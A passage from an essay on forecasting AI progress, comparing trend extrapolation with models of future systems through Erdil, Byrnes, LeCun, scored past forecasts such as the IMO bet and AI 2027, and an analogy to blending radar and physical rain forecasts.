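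As evidence, Erdil cites a series of people who expected future AI to be a better version of the AI they knew. In 2013 Frey and Osborne published an influential study of which jobs computers might take over. They assumed that a computer can do only what a programmer can write rules for, and deep learning soon proved them wrong. Other economists then described AI as a machine for making cheap predictions, which fit the systems of 2012 to 2019 well but generative AI badly.

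Erdil also reproduces a 2016 table by Andrew Ng, a leading machine-learning researcher, of what AI could and couldn't do. The table omits answering questions, understanding a text, generating images, programming and mathematics, the abilities people talked about most by 2025.

Ng was describing AI in 2016 rather than forecasting it, and Erdil chose the table with hindsight. The people in these examples also extended a description of AI, whereas METR extends a measured quantity, so someone can follow METR's trend without assuming that the AI of 2030 will be a chatbot. The history is therefore better evidence against picturing future AI as an improved version of today's AI than against using trend lines.

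The economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate of how much AI would add to economic output over ten years is Erdil's main recent example. It multiplies four numbers:

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.30 × 0.50 ≈ 0.7%

The first is the share of tasks, by wages, that language models could affect. The second is the share of those that would be worth automating, which comes from a study of computer vision. The third is the saving in labour costs on an automated task, and the fourth is labour's share of the task's total cost. (Erdil's reconstruction converts the 15% cost saving into a 17.6% productivity gain and gets 0.8%.)

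The first two numbers describe the AI of about 2023, and the estimate holds them fixed for a decade. If AI could do 60% of tasks and 80% of those were worth automating, the same multiplication would give 7.2%, about ten times as much. Erdil accepts 0.7% as reasonable for a technology that is just better language models, but he doesn't expect AI to stay like that for ten years. Most of Acemoglu's decade is still to come, and his figure could turn out to be about right for a different reason, such as companies being slow to adopt AI that could do far more.

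### A forecast that leaves out current abilities

Erdil's alternative is the brain-based calculation from the first section. By 2025 developers had at least as much computation and data for most tasks as a person has while growing up, so they lacked only a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. Erdil infers from the size of the genome that such an algorithm would take up much less than 100 megabytes.

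The calculation gives an equal chance of finding it to each factor of ten between the computation people have used so far and the evolutionary limit of 10^45 operations. If they have used C operations and that total grows by a factor of G, the chance that they find it is

P = log₁₀ G ÷ (45 − log₁₀ C)

With G at 1,000 by 2030, P is 3/19 (16%) if C is 10^26 and 3/15 (20%) if C is 10^30. Erdil uses the 20% and then halves it.

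The thousandfold growth from March 2025 to the end of 2030 is a reasonable assumption. It requires about 3.3-fold growth a year, slightly less than the 3.6-fold growth in physical computation mentioned earlier. The other assumptions are easy to vary.

| Assumption | Chance by 2030, before halving |
|---|---|
| Erdil's, with 10^30 operations used so far | 20% |
| 10^26 operations used so far | 16% |
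| Upper limit of 10^41, Cotra's median for evolution | 27% |
| Probability per factor of ten falls steadily to zero at the limit | 36% |
| Probability per factor of ten rises steadily from zero | 4% |

The starting point has little effect on the result. Most computation trains and runs models with known algorithms instead of searching for new ones, but even if only 1% of it counted as search, the chance would still be 18%. The shape of the distribution matters much more. An even spread expresses ignorance, and it implies that AI researchers might need nearly as much computation as blind evolution. But researchers can read each other's papers and study the brain, which is a reason to put more of the probability early in the distribution.

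The calculation also assumes that people find better algorithms by using more computation. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) offers some support for this. An earlier study had estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tested the key innovations in small models and could account for less than a tenfold gain. If much of the benefit appears only at large scale, researchers without large computers would have had trouble discovering it.

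Halving the result assumes that human-level AI has no chance of arriving by 2030 if the model is wrong. In the earlier notation, u is 50% and N is zero. If N were 10%, the answer would be 15% instead of 10%.

The calculation uses almost no information about what AI can do, only the fact that it hasn't yet matched people. By December 2026, growth at Erdil's rate would have covered about 0.9 of the three factors of ten. Removing that portion leaves about a 15% chance by the end of 2030, before halving. That figure would be the same whatever progress AI had made in the meantime, short of matching people. A forecaster who relied on this calculation alone would ignore much relevant evidence.

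Erdil's approach has done better at predicting the order in which abilities arrive. *Moravec's paradox* is the observation that some things people find easy, such as seeing and moving, are hard for machines, and vice versa. Evolution had a very long time to improve perception and movement but hardly any to improve scientific reasoning, so people are probably not very efficient at science. Erdil therefore expected AI to reach human level in science earlier than in perception and movement, although a 2023 study had treated the need for scientific skills as a sign that a job would resist automation. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, as Williams (2026) recounts in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, while robots still could not do the housework.

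### Emergence

Steinhardt reached a similar conclusion in 2022 from the history of machine learning. An early essay in his series argues that increases in scale often bring qualitative changes, which he calls *emergence*. For instance, a network studied in 2021 solved its training problems perfectly after 1,000 training steps but got almost no new problems right. Its accuracy on new problems began to rise only after about 100,000 steps and was nearly perfect by a million. GPT-3 could learn a task from a few examples in its prompt, although nobody had trained it to do so.

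*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) uses a narrower definition, in which an ability is emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. So nobody can predict such an ability just by extrapolating from the performance of smaller models.

Steinhardt goes further, arguing that pure extrapolation undermines itself because one of the trends is that trends break more and more often. He dates four breaks to about 1995, about 2015, 2020 and 2021. The first two are the rise of machine learning, as storage became cheap, and the rise of deep learning, as computation became cheap. Those breaks changed a whole field over many years, while the last two were findings about particular networks. Small surprises from last year are also much easier to remember than those from the 1970s. Steinhardt admits that selection and recency probably affect his list,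 though he offered to bet on more breaks to come. His four examples show that trends do break, but they differ too much in size to establish that breaks are becoming more frequent.

### Jumps that depend on the metric

Some of these jumps may come from how researchers score tests, an argument that Schaeffer and colleagues made in 2023 and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises. Many tests give credit only for a completely correct answer. Suppose an answer has ten symbols and a model gets each one right independently with the same probability. If that probability is 50%, the model gets the whole answer right 0.1% of the time. At 80% this rises to 11%, and at 95% to 60%. A graph of complete answers would show almost no progress and then a sudden jump, even though the model improved steadily. Schaeffer and colleagues found that many jumps disappeared when they used smoother measures.

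Later work disputes how many sudden jumps in ability come from the choice of metric. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) points to tasks that still show such jumps, including modular arithmetic and translation from French to English. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compares models by how well they predict text instead of by size. On some tasks, models do no better than chance until their prediction error falls below a certain level, and this threshold remains with continuous measures.

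The same paper argues that a smooth measure can hide a real change. On questions with four options, each correct equally often, a model that always gives the first option 100% has an average Brier score of 1.5, summed over the options. A model that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75. Lower is better, so the score has improved by half, although neither model's answers depend on the question. A graph of the score can therefore show steady progress before a model has learned anything about the questions.

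Another view is that the jumps are real but have a more general cause. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes work by Lu and colleagues, who concluded that the supposedly emergent abilities result from in-context learning combined with memory and knowledge of language. If they are right, many of the surprises have the same explanation, but a forecaster before GPT-3 would still have had to foresee in-context learning.

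Forecasters often need to predict the all-or-nothing score, because a program with one wrong line may not run. To predict it from a smoother measure, they have to know which measure to follow and what level the task requires. This is sometimes possible. METR scores many tasks as success or failure, and the time horizon it calculates from them rises fairly steadily. So the work on metrics supports extrapolating abilities that somebody has a good way to measure in advance, but it doesn't help with abilities that nobody has thought of testing, like the ones missing from Ng's table.

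### A different design

A forecaster can also expect present trends to continue but give them little weight, because they think the system that matters will work differently. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, argued this in 2025. He thinks language models will never do certain things that people can, such as founding a company and growing it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue with no help. In his view, this takes a learning algorithm like the human cortex's, which nobody has worked out yet.

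Byrnes expects the algorithm to be fairly simple. The cortex repeats roughly the same circuit about 100 million times, and the genome has only about 25,000 genes to specify the brain and the rest of the body. People who lived on the savannah had the same brain design as the people who later built rockets.

If Byrnes is right, most measurements of current AI have little bearing on when the decisive system will arrive. He guesses that training it would take less than a thousandth of the computation used to train the leading language models of 2022. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, he lists three estimates of how long better algorithms take to halve the computation that language models need, all between six and eight months. He wouldn't expect those rates to hold for a brain-like design. Readers of his 2025 essay objected that several rival architectures have matched the standard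 one without clearly beating it, which could mean that scale matters more than design.

Byrnes's main argument against language models is that once training ends, they can learn only in context, from the text in front of them. He imagines training a model on data with all linear algebra removed, then giving it the textbooks. He predicts that it would fail at hard problems, because each concept depends on several others and the model has to work them all out again for every word it writes. A person would study for months, and their brain would change as they learned.

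Nobody has run this experiment. One critic replied that a model might learn to write explanations suited to itself and build on them, and that automating AI research may not require a new field of mathematics. *Prosaic Continual Learning* similarly argues that notes and longer contexts will help a lot. It reports that the model Kimi K2.5 kept bringing up an irrelevant note about an apple while Claude ignored it, and predicts that models will keep getting better at using notes. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* quotes Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicting that continual learning "gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. This prediction is hard to score because good notes might satisfy Douglas but wouldn't satisfy Byrnes.

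The Riemann proof is a better test of Byrnes's 2025 expectation that language models would remain ordinary research aids, in the same category as search engines and code editors. He used the Riemann hypothesis as an analogy for how a simple idea might stay hidden from people who spend billions looking for it. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, forecasters on Metaculus still expected a resolution around 2035 just before the announcement. Alpöge describes guiding Claude to the right setting, after which it "far outpaced me near the finish line", which is more than a search engine does.

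Byrnes had already changed his position somewhat. In an interview in early 2026, he said he should never have predicted a "plateau" and would probably have been surprised by how much language models could do. He still expected them to be unable to keep inventing concepts and building further concepts on them for years.

It's unclear whether the Riemann proof is an example of such work. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, stresses Alpöge's months of guidance and says that, as far as he had heard, the proof contained no new techniques. He also notes that it relied on Lean, a language for writing proofs that computers can check, and on a library of more than two million lines of existing mathematics. Few other fields have anything similar. But Alpöge describes new ideas in the argument and credits Claude with a step that he thought would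 astonish other mathematicians. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that mathematicians were struggling to read the millions of lines of code, which came without an explanatory paper.

The proof is strong evidence against the idea that language models are merely convenient tools, but weaker evidence against Byrnes's claim about decades of cumulative invention. That claim is also hard to refute, because he allows that language models can do anything similar enough to their training data, and people can interpret "similar" very broadly after the fact.

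### An expected stall

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks language models will stall because they learn from the wrong material. In a lecture reported by Brown University (2026), he called the industry's bet that they will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS." He wants to build *world models*, which predict what will happen after an action and can therefore plan. His company, AMI Labs, has raised over a billion dollars to build them.

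IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), from a Chinese technology site, gives his main calculation. A large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, or word-sized pieces of text, at about three bytes each. This comes to 60–90 terabytes, which LeCun rounds to 100. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about two megabytes a second:

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes ≈ 115 terabytes

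A small child has seen as much data as a large language model has read in training, and a person would need thousands of years to read that much text. Yann LeCun concludes that training on text alone can never produce human-level AI.

The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. Someone looking at a wall receives nearly the same data from one moment to the next, so a learner may get much less from a byte of vision than from a byte of text. People born blind reach human-level intelligence without any of the 115 terabytes of visual data. Leading models also now train on images as well as text, and practise on problems whose answers a computer can check.

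LeCun's description of what AI can and can't do has held up better. IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026) reports his view that language models excel at programming and mathematics because these involve predictable sequences. The Riemann proof therefore doesn't contradict him. He noted that a teenager learns to drive in a few hours of practice, while no company had a car that could drive itself everywhere. In a July 2026 talk, covered in French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*, he called language models "completely useless, essentially" for video and industrial sensor data.

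Pretraining already reduces the number of demonstrations that robots need, as the previous section described, so "useless" is too strong for the techniques behind these models. The gap between AI's abilities in mathematics and housework is real, but Erdil's argument from evolution also predicts it, without predicting a stall, so a forecaster can't use the gap to choose between the two views.

### Earlier, later or wider?

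Giving current systems less weight can make a timeline longer or shorter, depending on which forecast gets that weight instead. In this invented example, extrapolation reaches 50% in 2040, and the forecaster moves half the weight to one of three alternatives.

| Forecast | By 2030 | By 2040 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation alone | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| Alternative: the task is easier than it looks | 30% | 70% | 95% |
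| Resulting mixture | 20% | 60% | 93% |
| Alternative: present methods stall | 2% | 15% | 40% |
| Resulting mixture | 6% | 33% | 65% |
| Alternative: an unknown design | 20% | 50% | 70% |
| Resulting mixture | 15% | 50% | 80% |

The unknown design leaves the median where it was and makes both very early and very late dates more likely.

Erdil wrote to persuade people who expected little from AI. The essay implies much faster change than a forecast like Acemoglu's, but perhaps not faster than the trend lines of late 2026. Lifland and colleagues think a Superhuman AI Researcher will more likely than not arrive in 2027. If computation kept growing at Erdil's rate, it would cover half of the remaining factors of ten between 2039 and 2043. The milestones differ, and Erdil considers this calculation too conservative, but a forecaster who moved weight to it from the 2026 trends would probably end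 up with a later date.

People who expect a stall usually forecast later dates. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that since skilled immigrants fit into the economy quickly, companies would be using AI far more widely if it had a human worker's abilities. He expects what he calls actual AGI within "the next decade or two".

If present methods fail, how much later powerful AI arrives depends on what replaces them. One of Byrnes's readers argued that language models are the only reason anyone expects powerful AI soon, so if they fail, no one should expect a better design within ten years. Another replied that a training run using about as much computation as a human lifetime costs only around $200,000 and will cost perhaps $30,000 in five years, which lets many more people try new designs. On those grounds alone, though, the second reader wouldn't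 put the chance of a better design within ten years much above 25%.

Byrnes said in 2025 that the new design would probably take five to 25 years, though it could take less time or more. Adopting his view would bring the date forward for someone who expected human-level AI in 2070 and push it back for someone who expected it in 2028. It would also change what the forecaster watches for. Byrnes expects the new design to go from seeming irrelevant to producing superintelligence in at most about two years, so someone tracking trends in language models might get no warning.

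## Which kind of evidence has predicted AI progress better?

It may be years before anyone knows whether Byrnes and LeCun are right about language models, but five earlier AI forecasts can already be checked. Over one to three years, extending a well-measured trend has worked better than relying on impressions, though it has often underestimated progress. Models of future systems have been tested less often.

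### A century to go

In 2012 the economist Robin Hanson, an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993, guessed in *AI Progress Estimate* that in twenty years AI had covered 5–10% of the distance from its starting point to human-level ability, without noticeable acceleration. A few colleagues who had been in the field that long roughly agreed. At 5–10% every twenty years, the remaining distance would take another 180 to 380 years. Hanson concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away at current rates, and perhaps many centuries.

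This is pure extrapolation of a quantity that nobody had measured, and the result depends mostly on the assumption of a constant rate. With 7.5% covered by 2012, the rest would take 247 years at a constant rate, about 42 years if the rate doubled every ten years from then on, and about 26 years if it doubled every five.

The answer also depends heavily on who gives the estimate. Hanson kept asking researchers until 2017, and AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* applies the same arithmetic to about 15 of their answers. The median is 372 years from 2020, compared with 36 years for a 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers. Within that survey, the answers of the eight people with at least 20 years in their subfield imply 142 years, while those of the 69 with less than ten imply 24. The more experienced researchers were averaging over slow decades that the newer ones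 hadn't seen, and two thirds of all respondents said progress was speeding up. Grace (2015) had already noted in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?* that experts asked directly for a date said 30 or 40 years, far sooner than the progress estimates implied.

It is too early to tell whether Hanson's forecast of a century is wrong. But at his rate, AI should have covered only another 3.5–7% of the distance to human-level ability since 2012. That might fairly describe robotic grasping, where one of his respondents had seen less than 1% in twenty years, but it describes language and mathematics very poorly. The most impressive demonstration Hanson saw at the 2012 conference was a program that described short videos in sentences, and human judges rated only 27% of those sentences true.

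### The contest on MATH and MMLU

In August 2021, Steinhardt's research group began a contest on the platform Hypermind, where professional forecasters predicted the best AI scores on four benchmarks for each June from 2022 to 2025. Two of the benchmarks were MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to postgraduate level. The other two tested video recognition and the classification of adversarial images. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) gives the first results.

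| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | About 68% |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Adversarial images | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

The MATH and MMLU results were both far out in the tails of the forecasts. The record on MATH was 6.9% when the contest began, and the forecasters did not expect it to pass 50% until 2025. Steinhardt thought even that was too optimistic.

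The MATH miss was partly an accident of timing. Google published the 50.3% result on the day the question closed. A day earlier the record was still about 7%, so the same forecast would have been too high. Timing doesn't explain the MMLU miss, though Hypermind's software may have contributed by limiting how wide a distribution forecasters could enter. Eli Lifland, who took part, thought a wider limit might have brought the MMLU result inside his 90% interval, but almost certainly not the MATH result. Steinhardt had also paid a well-regarded forecasting group about $2,500 for a separate MATH forecast, with no such limit. The 2022 score was around the 75th percentile of that group's forecast for 2026.

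Forecasters did better in the second year. In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023, and in *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) he checks both the numbers and his reasoning. The MATH result was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and the MMLU result was at the 66th percentile. Metaculus forecasters did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH, but their MMLU forecasts were again far too low.

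Steinhardt combined the overall trend with a list of specific improvements that researchers might make, such as larger models and better prompting. Most of these improvements happened, and he judged that many had roughly the effect he expected. The main thing he missed was that larger models would also train on more data. Combining the trend with expectations about the next system worked well, but on only two questions over one year.

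The contest also tests a blend, since the forecasters could use any method. A cleaner comparison comes from the 2022 tournament whose forecasts Hadshar put into Cotra's model. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 questions that had resolved by 2025. Superforecasters had given the eventual outcome a probability of 9.3% for MATH and 7.2% for MMLU, while experts had given 21.4% and 25%. Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend, but they also did no better than one that predicted no change. Many of the questions were about things that change slowly, such as energy technology, or about unlikely events that didn't happen, so this is only weak evidence for extrapolating AI trends.

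### GPT-2030

Steinhardt (2023) drew a lesson from these surprises in *What will GPT 2030 look like*, arguing that people tend to forecast by taking the best current system and adding whatever improvements feel reasonable. He calls this zeroth-order forecasting. He prefers first-order forecasting, which means measuring the past rate of improvement, extending it, and then considering what might speed it up or slow it down. He used this method to describe "GPT2030", an imaginary language model of 2030.

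Steinhardt used this method to estimate how much work such a model could do. The computation used to train GPT-3 would have been enough to run it for about 3,400 years at human thinking speed. He projected that the largest training run of 2030 would use 10^28 operations, 33,000 times as many as GPT-3's. Developers usually split extra training computation about equally between a larger model and more data, so each step of running the 2030 model would take only about 180 times as much computation as a step of GPT-3, and the computation used to train it would be enough for about 180 times as many steps. He multiplied by four because GPT-3 had been too large for its data, then reduced the result in case data ran short. This gave 1.8 million years of work, with a range from 0.4 to 10 million.

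Other numbers came from thinking about the future system. He spent more than ten hours studying data on chips and model sizes but remained very unsure how fast models would run. He settled on five times human speed because that was roughly where going faster would stop being useful. The forecast therefore combines both methods but relies mostly on extrapolation.

| Prediction for 2030 | Position in late 2026 |
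|---|---|
| Superhuman at coding | Met in contests, but companies still needed human engineers |
| Superhuman at hacking | Largely met |
| Better than most mathematicians at proving well-posed theorems | Met |
| Works for several human days before needing help | Probably met for some software tasks |
| Runs machine-learning experiments while people choose them and judge the results | Partly met |
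| Five times human thinking speed (range 0.5 to 20) | Plausible, but METR's timings measure whole tasks |
| 1.8 million years of work from the training computers | No public figures |
| Copies share 2,500 years of learning a day | No sign of this in ordinary use |
| Training on unfamiliar data, such as network traffic or brain scans | Too loosely worded to score |
| A training run of 10^28 operations | No known run of this size |
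| 40% chance that a general model can assemble a detailed model car | Not met, with four years left |

80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* reports that AI found software flaws that experts had missed for decades and then ran elaborate attacks on real companies. It also reports that AI solved hundreds of important mathematical problems in October 2026, a month before the Riemann proof. In his concrete version of the mathematics prediction, Steinhardt gave only a 50% chance that GPT2030 would solve more of five random theorems from a combinatorics journal than the median member of a university mathematics department, and do so faster. Nobody seems to have run that exact test, but it's hard to believe the models of late 2026 would fail it.

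On autonomy, METR's estimate of AI's time horizon was about 12 hours in February 2026, one or two doublings short of several working days. At four months per doubling, it would have reached that length between June and October. The match with Steinhardt's wording is loose, because the time horizon measures the length of tasks that AI fails half the time.

The abilities that people can check mostly arrived three or four years early, while the predictions about robots and computation are still unresolved. In a comment on the forecast, Kokotajlo had suggested why abilities might arrive early. If the AI of 2030 greatly speeds up AI research, the AI of 2027 should already speed it up somewhat, so the abilities Steinhardt expected in 2030 would arrive sooner. A trend measured before AI could contribute much to research doesn't include this speedup.

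### A gold medal by 2025

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly six-problem contest for the best high-school mathematicians. In November 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about how likely an AI was to win gold by 2025. Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, put the chance below 8%. Yudkowsky had said it was at least 16%, and since he didn't revise that figure, Christiano treated it as exactly 16%.

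*OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* reports that an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six IMO problems in July 2025 and scored 35 out of 42, enough for gold. Willison (2025) reports the same score for a Google model in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*. Christiano later confirmed that Yudkowsky's side had won.

Bayes' rule says how far this should shift the odds between them:

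new odds = old odds × (0.16 ÷ 0.08) = old odds × 2

Someone who had trusted the two men equally should now favour Yudkowsky by two to one, which Christiano calls one bit of credit. If no AI had won gold, the odds would have shifted towards Christiano by a factor of about 1.1 (0.92 ÷ 0.84), or roughly an eighth of a bit. Someone who had favoured Christiano by 99 to one would need seven independent results like this one before favouring Yudkowsky.

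Even a factor of two is probably too much. It assumes that each man's number reflected his whole worldview, when neither had thought about the question for long. One reader suggested a factor of about 1.05, and Christiano agreed that not updating much would be reasonable. He also said there was almost no trend to extrapolate, because few people had worked on machine theorem proving. The bet therefore tested two people's intuitions rather than extrapolation or a detailed model of a future system.

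The 2025 contest problems weaken the result further. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that a normal year has two hard problems, but 2025 had a single extremely hard one, which both models missed. The other five were no harder than problems AI could already solve. With a more typical set, the same models might have fallen short of gold, and Christiano would have won the bet.

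Both men were also more surprised than some other forecasters. An early play-money prediction market traded at 58% before one participant bet it down to 40%. But superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave the gold medal only a 2.3% chance, and the experts gave it 8.6%. Christiano had said in advance that a gold medal would also raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040, perhaps from 25% to 40%, which likewise doubles the odds.

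### The AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how AI might go from the assistants of 2025 to superintelligence around the end of 2027. The scenario draws on trends, wargames and expert feedback, so it combines both kinds of evidence. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the most likely single year, though their median estimates were somewhat later.

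In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's first year with what happened. They estimated how fast each quantity had progressed relative to the scenario, and found that the overall pace was about 65% of the scenario's. At that pace, an event the scenario placed 20 months after publication would happen after about 31 months.

The individual results varied widely. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October rather than in June as predicted. AI also sped up AI research less than predicted, mainly because the scenario's authors had lowered their estimate of how large the speedup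 was to begin with.

Even for the time horizon, the measured pace of progress depends on which forecast is used for comparison. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the authors' model that matched the scenario's speed. It was only 0.66 times as fast as in the graph they originally published, which contained an error and showed a steeper curve.

The total also depends on the averaging method. Averaging over categories gave 58–66%. Taking each prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, though the forecasters trusted this method less. In July 2026 they added a preliminary figure of about 75%, and by August they put the pace at roughly 70–90%. They had added new data but also dropped some old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, so faster progress doesn't explain all of the rise. Most of their qualitative predictions for 2025 had held up,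 but they counted mid-2026 as more of a miss. For instance, China had not merged its AI projects as the scenario described.

The forecasters graded their own work, though they published the predictions and their results. A more serious limitation is that 2025 was easier to predict than later years, since the predictions for it mostly extended existing trends. The scenario's distinctive claim is that AI will then speed up its own development enormously. That claim comes from a model of future systems, and a year of benchmark scores hardly tests it. The first real evidence on it came in November 2026, when Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario, which surprised them.

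### A bad method or a badly chosen trend?

Hanson's estimate and METR's time horizon are both extrapolations, but the failure of one doesn't discredit the other. The choice of curve alone can shift a forecast by decades. A straight line from GPT-2's two-second horizon to o3's 110 minutes rises by about 18 minutes a year. It gives about two hours for February 2026, when a model with an estimated horizon of 12 hours was released, and doesn't reach 12 hours until the late 2050s. The exponential reaches 12 hours about nine months after the model's release.

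Some signs that a trend will be a poor guide are visible beforehand, although it is easier to pick the right curve in hindsight. Scores on MATH were still very low in 2021, and a straight line is a poor guide at that stage, as Erdil argued. The benchmark also had almost no history. Its creators had found that scores rose very slowly as models grew, and a forecaster who extended that relationship would have expected little progress without better algorithms. A reader of Steinhardt's results suggested looking instead at what usually happens after researchers publish a new benchmark. On LAMBADA, an earlier language test, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. That is also evidence from existing systems, and it would have made 50% on MATH much less surprising.

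Even forecasts based on reasonable trends have recently tended to underestimate AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that over 18 months superforecasters underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Todd's own March 2025 projection of the trend to the end of 2026 was also too slow. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster reports that a time-horizon prediction made in January looked clearly too conservative by early March.

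The errors don't all go the same way, though. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares 421 people's predictions with the results. The median prediction was almost exactly right on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems (40% predicted, 40.7% actual). It was too low on Cybench, a cybersecurity test (62% against 82%), and too high on SWE-bench Verified (88% against 80.9%). Forecasters also expected three AI companies to reach a combined annualized revenue of $16 billion, about half the actual $30.4 billion. Many had extrapolated from growth of two or three times a year, but revenue grew nearly fivefold. Predicting faster progress on everything in response to recent surprises would have made the SWE-bench error larger.

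### Why the record is so thin

Five forecasts are a small sample, and they aren't independent. Steinhardt was behind two of them, both of which include scores on MATH, and the olympiad bet is also about mathematics. All but Hanson's cover 2021 to 2026, when language models improved quickly, so anyone who leaned towards faster progress tended to look accurate. The same leaning would have looked inaccurate in Moravec's time. The growth-rate errors in Cotra's 2020 report add another case, but from the same period.

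People also remember forecasts that ended in a surprise. The forecast of 12.7% on MATH became famous because the result was 50.3%, while hardly anyone mentions the FrontierMath forecast that was right. Forecasts that were too fast are easy to find. *2025 in AI predictions* includes Elon Musk's prediction that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, which it grades as mostly false. It also includes a 60% chance, given by one forecaster, that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. Another company's model proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of those problems, in November 2026.

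Forecasters' accuracy over a year or two doesn't show whose long-range forecasts to trust. In Epoch AI's survey, people who expected machines to outperform workers at every task by 2030 were about as accurate on short-range questions as those who expected it later. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's short-run accuracy and their estimates of catastrophic risks by 2100.

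Forecasts of transformative AI are still almost impossible to score, because it hasn't arrived and most forecasters never expected it by now. Suppose that in 2020 one person gave it a 10% chance of arriving by December 2026 and another gave it 1%. Its absence favours the second forecast by only 0.99 to 0.90, or 1.1 to 1. An arrival in 2027 would be strong evidence against the views of anyone who had thought it nearly impossible, but it would still be a single event, and forecasters might well disagree about whether it had happened.

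## Should the weight fall as the forecast looks further ahead?

Nobody can yet score a ten-year forecast of transformative AI, but people who forecast rain or the cost of technology have scored extrapolations thousands of times. In both fields, extrapolations get worse the further ahead they look. If forecasts based on a model of the future system don't get worse as quickly, extrapolation should get less weight as the forecast looks further ahead. How fast its weight should fall depends on the size of each method's errors, which meteorologists can measure and AI forecasters mostly have to guess.

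### Rain over the next few hours

Forecasters have two main ways to predict this afternoon's rain. They can take the latest radar images, work out which way the rain is moving, and assume it will keep moving that way. Meteorologists call this *nowcasting*. They can also run a physical model, which simulates the atmosphere using the equations of physics.

*Precipitation forecast skill of numerical weather prediction models and radar nowcasts* (Lin, Vasić and colleagues, 2005) compared the two methods over the United States. These are the results for 21 days in 2003 and 2004, with two physical models.

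| Measure | Radar extrapolation at the start | Physical models throughout | Models catch up after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of actual rain that was forecast | Over 80% | About 50% | 5–6 hours |
| Share of forecast rain that didn't fall | Under 25% | About 65% | 7–8 hours |
| Hits as a share of hits, misses and false alarms | Over 60% | About 30% | 7–8 hours |

A second study, which covered 35 days and used two other models, also found that physical models overtook radar extrapolation at about six hours. Radar shows where it is raining now, but extrapolation leaves out the growth and decay of storms. The physical models start with a less accurate picture of the rain but lose almost no skill over the next nine to 12 hours, because they simulate the large-scale flow of the air.

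The point at which physical models overtake extrapolation moves as the methods improve. Pierce, Seed and colleagues report in *Nowcasting* that physical models detailed enough to simulate individual storms have cut the useful range of extrapolation to a few hours. Researchers had tried to improve extrapolation by projecting each storm's growth forward as well as its motion, but gained almost nothing.

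Machine learning has since improved radar-based forecasts further. *MW-Nowcast* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that predicts six hours of rain from nine radar images taken ten minutes apart. It predicts a storm's longer-lasting overall structure separately from the short-lived bursts within it. On test data from the United States, Europe and China, its six-hour forecasts of the most intense rain were as good as a leading earlier network's three-hour forecasts. The researchers didn't compare it with a physical model, so the new crossing point is unknown.

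### Blending the two

In 2006, Bowler, Pierce and Seed described the Short-Term Ensemble Prediction System (STEPS), which combines both methods. Imhoff, De Cruz and colleagues built a recent successor, described in *Scale-dependent blending of ensemble rainfall nowcasts and numerical weather prediction* (2023). It splits the rain map into eight layers, from features hundreds of kilometres wide down to very small ones, and sets separate weights for each layer.

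The weights depend on ρ, the expected correlation between a source's forecast and the actual rain. For radar extrapolation, ρ starts at one and falls as the forecast reaches further ahead. For the physical model, it starts at the model's current skill and drifts towards its average over recent days. STEPS converts each correlation into a ratio of explained to unexplained variation, λ = ρ² ÷ (1 − ρ²), and gives radar the weight

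w = ρ(radar) · √(λ(radar) ÷ (λ(radar) + λ(model)))

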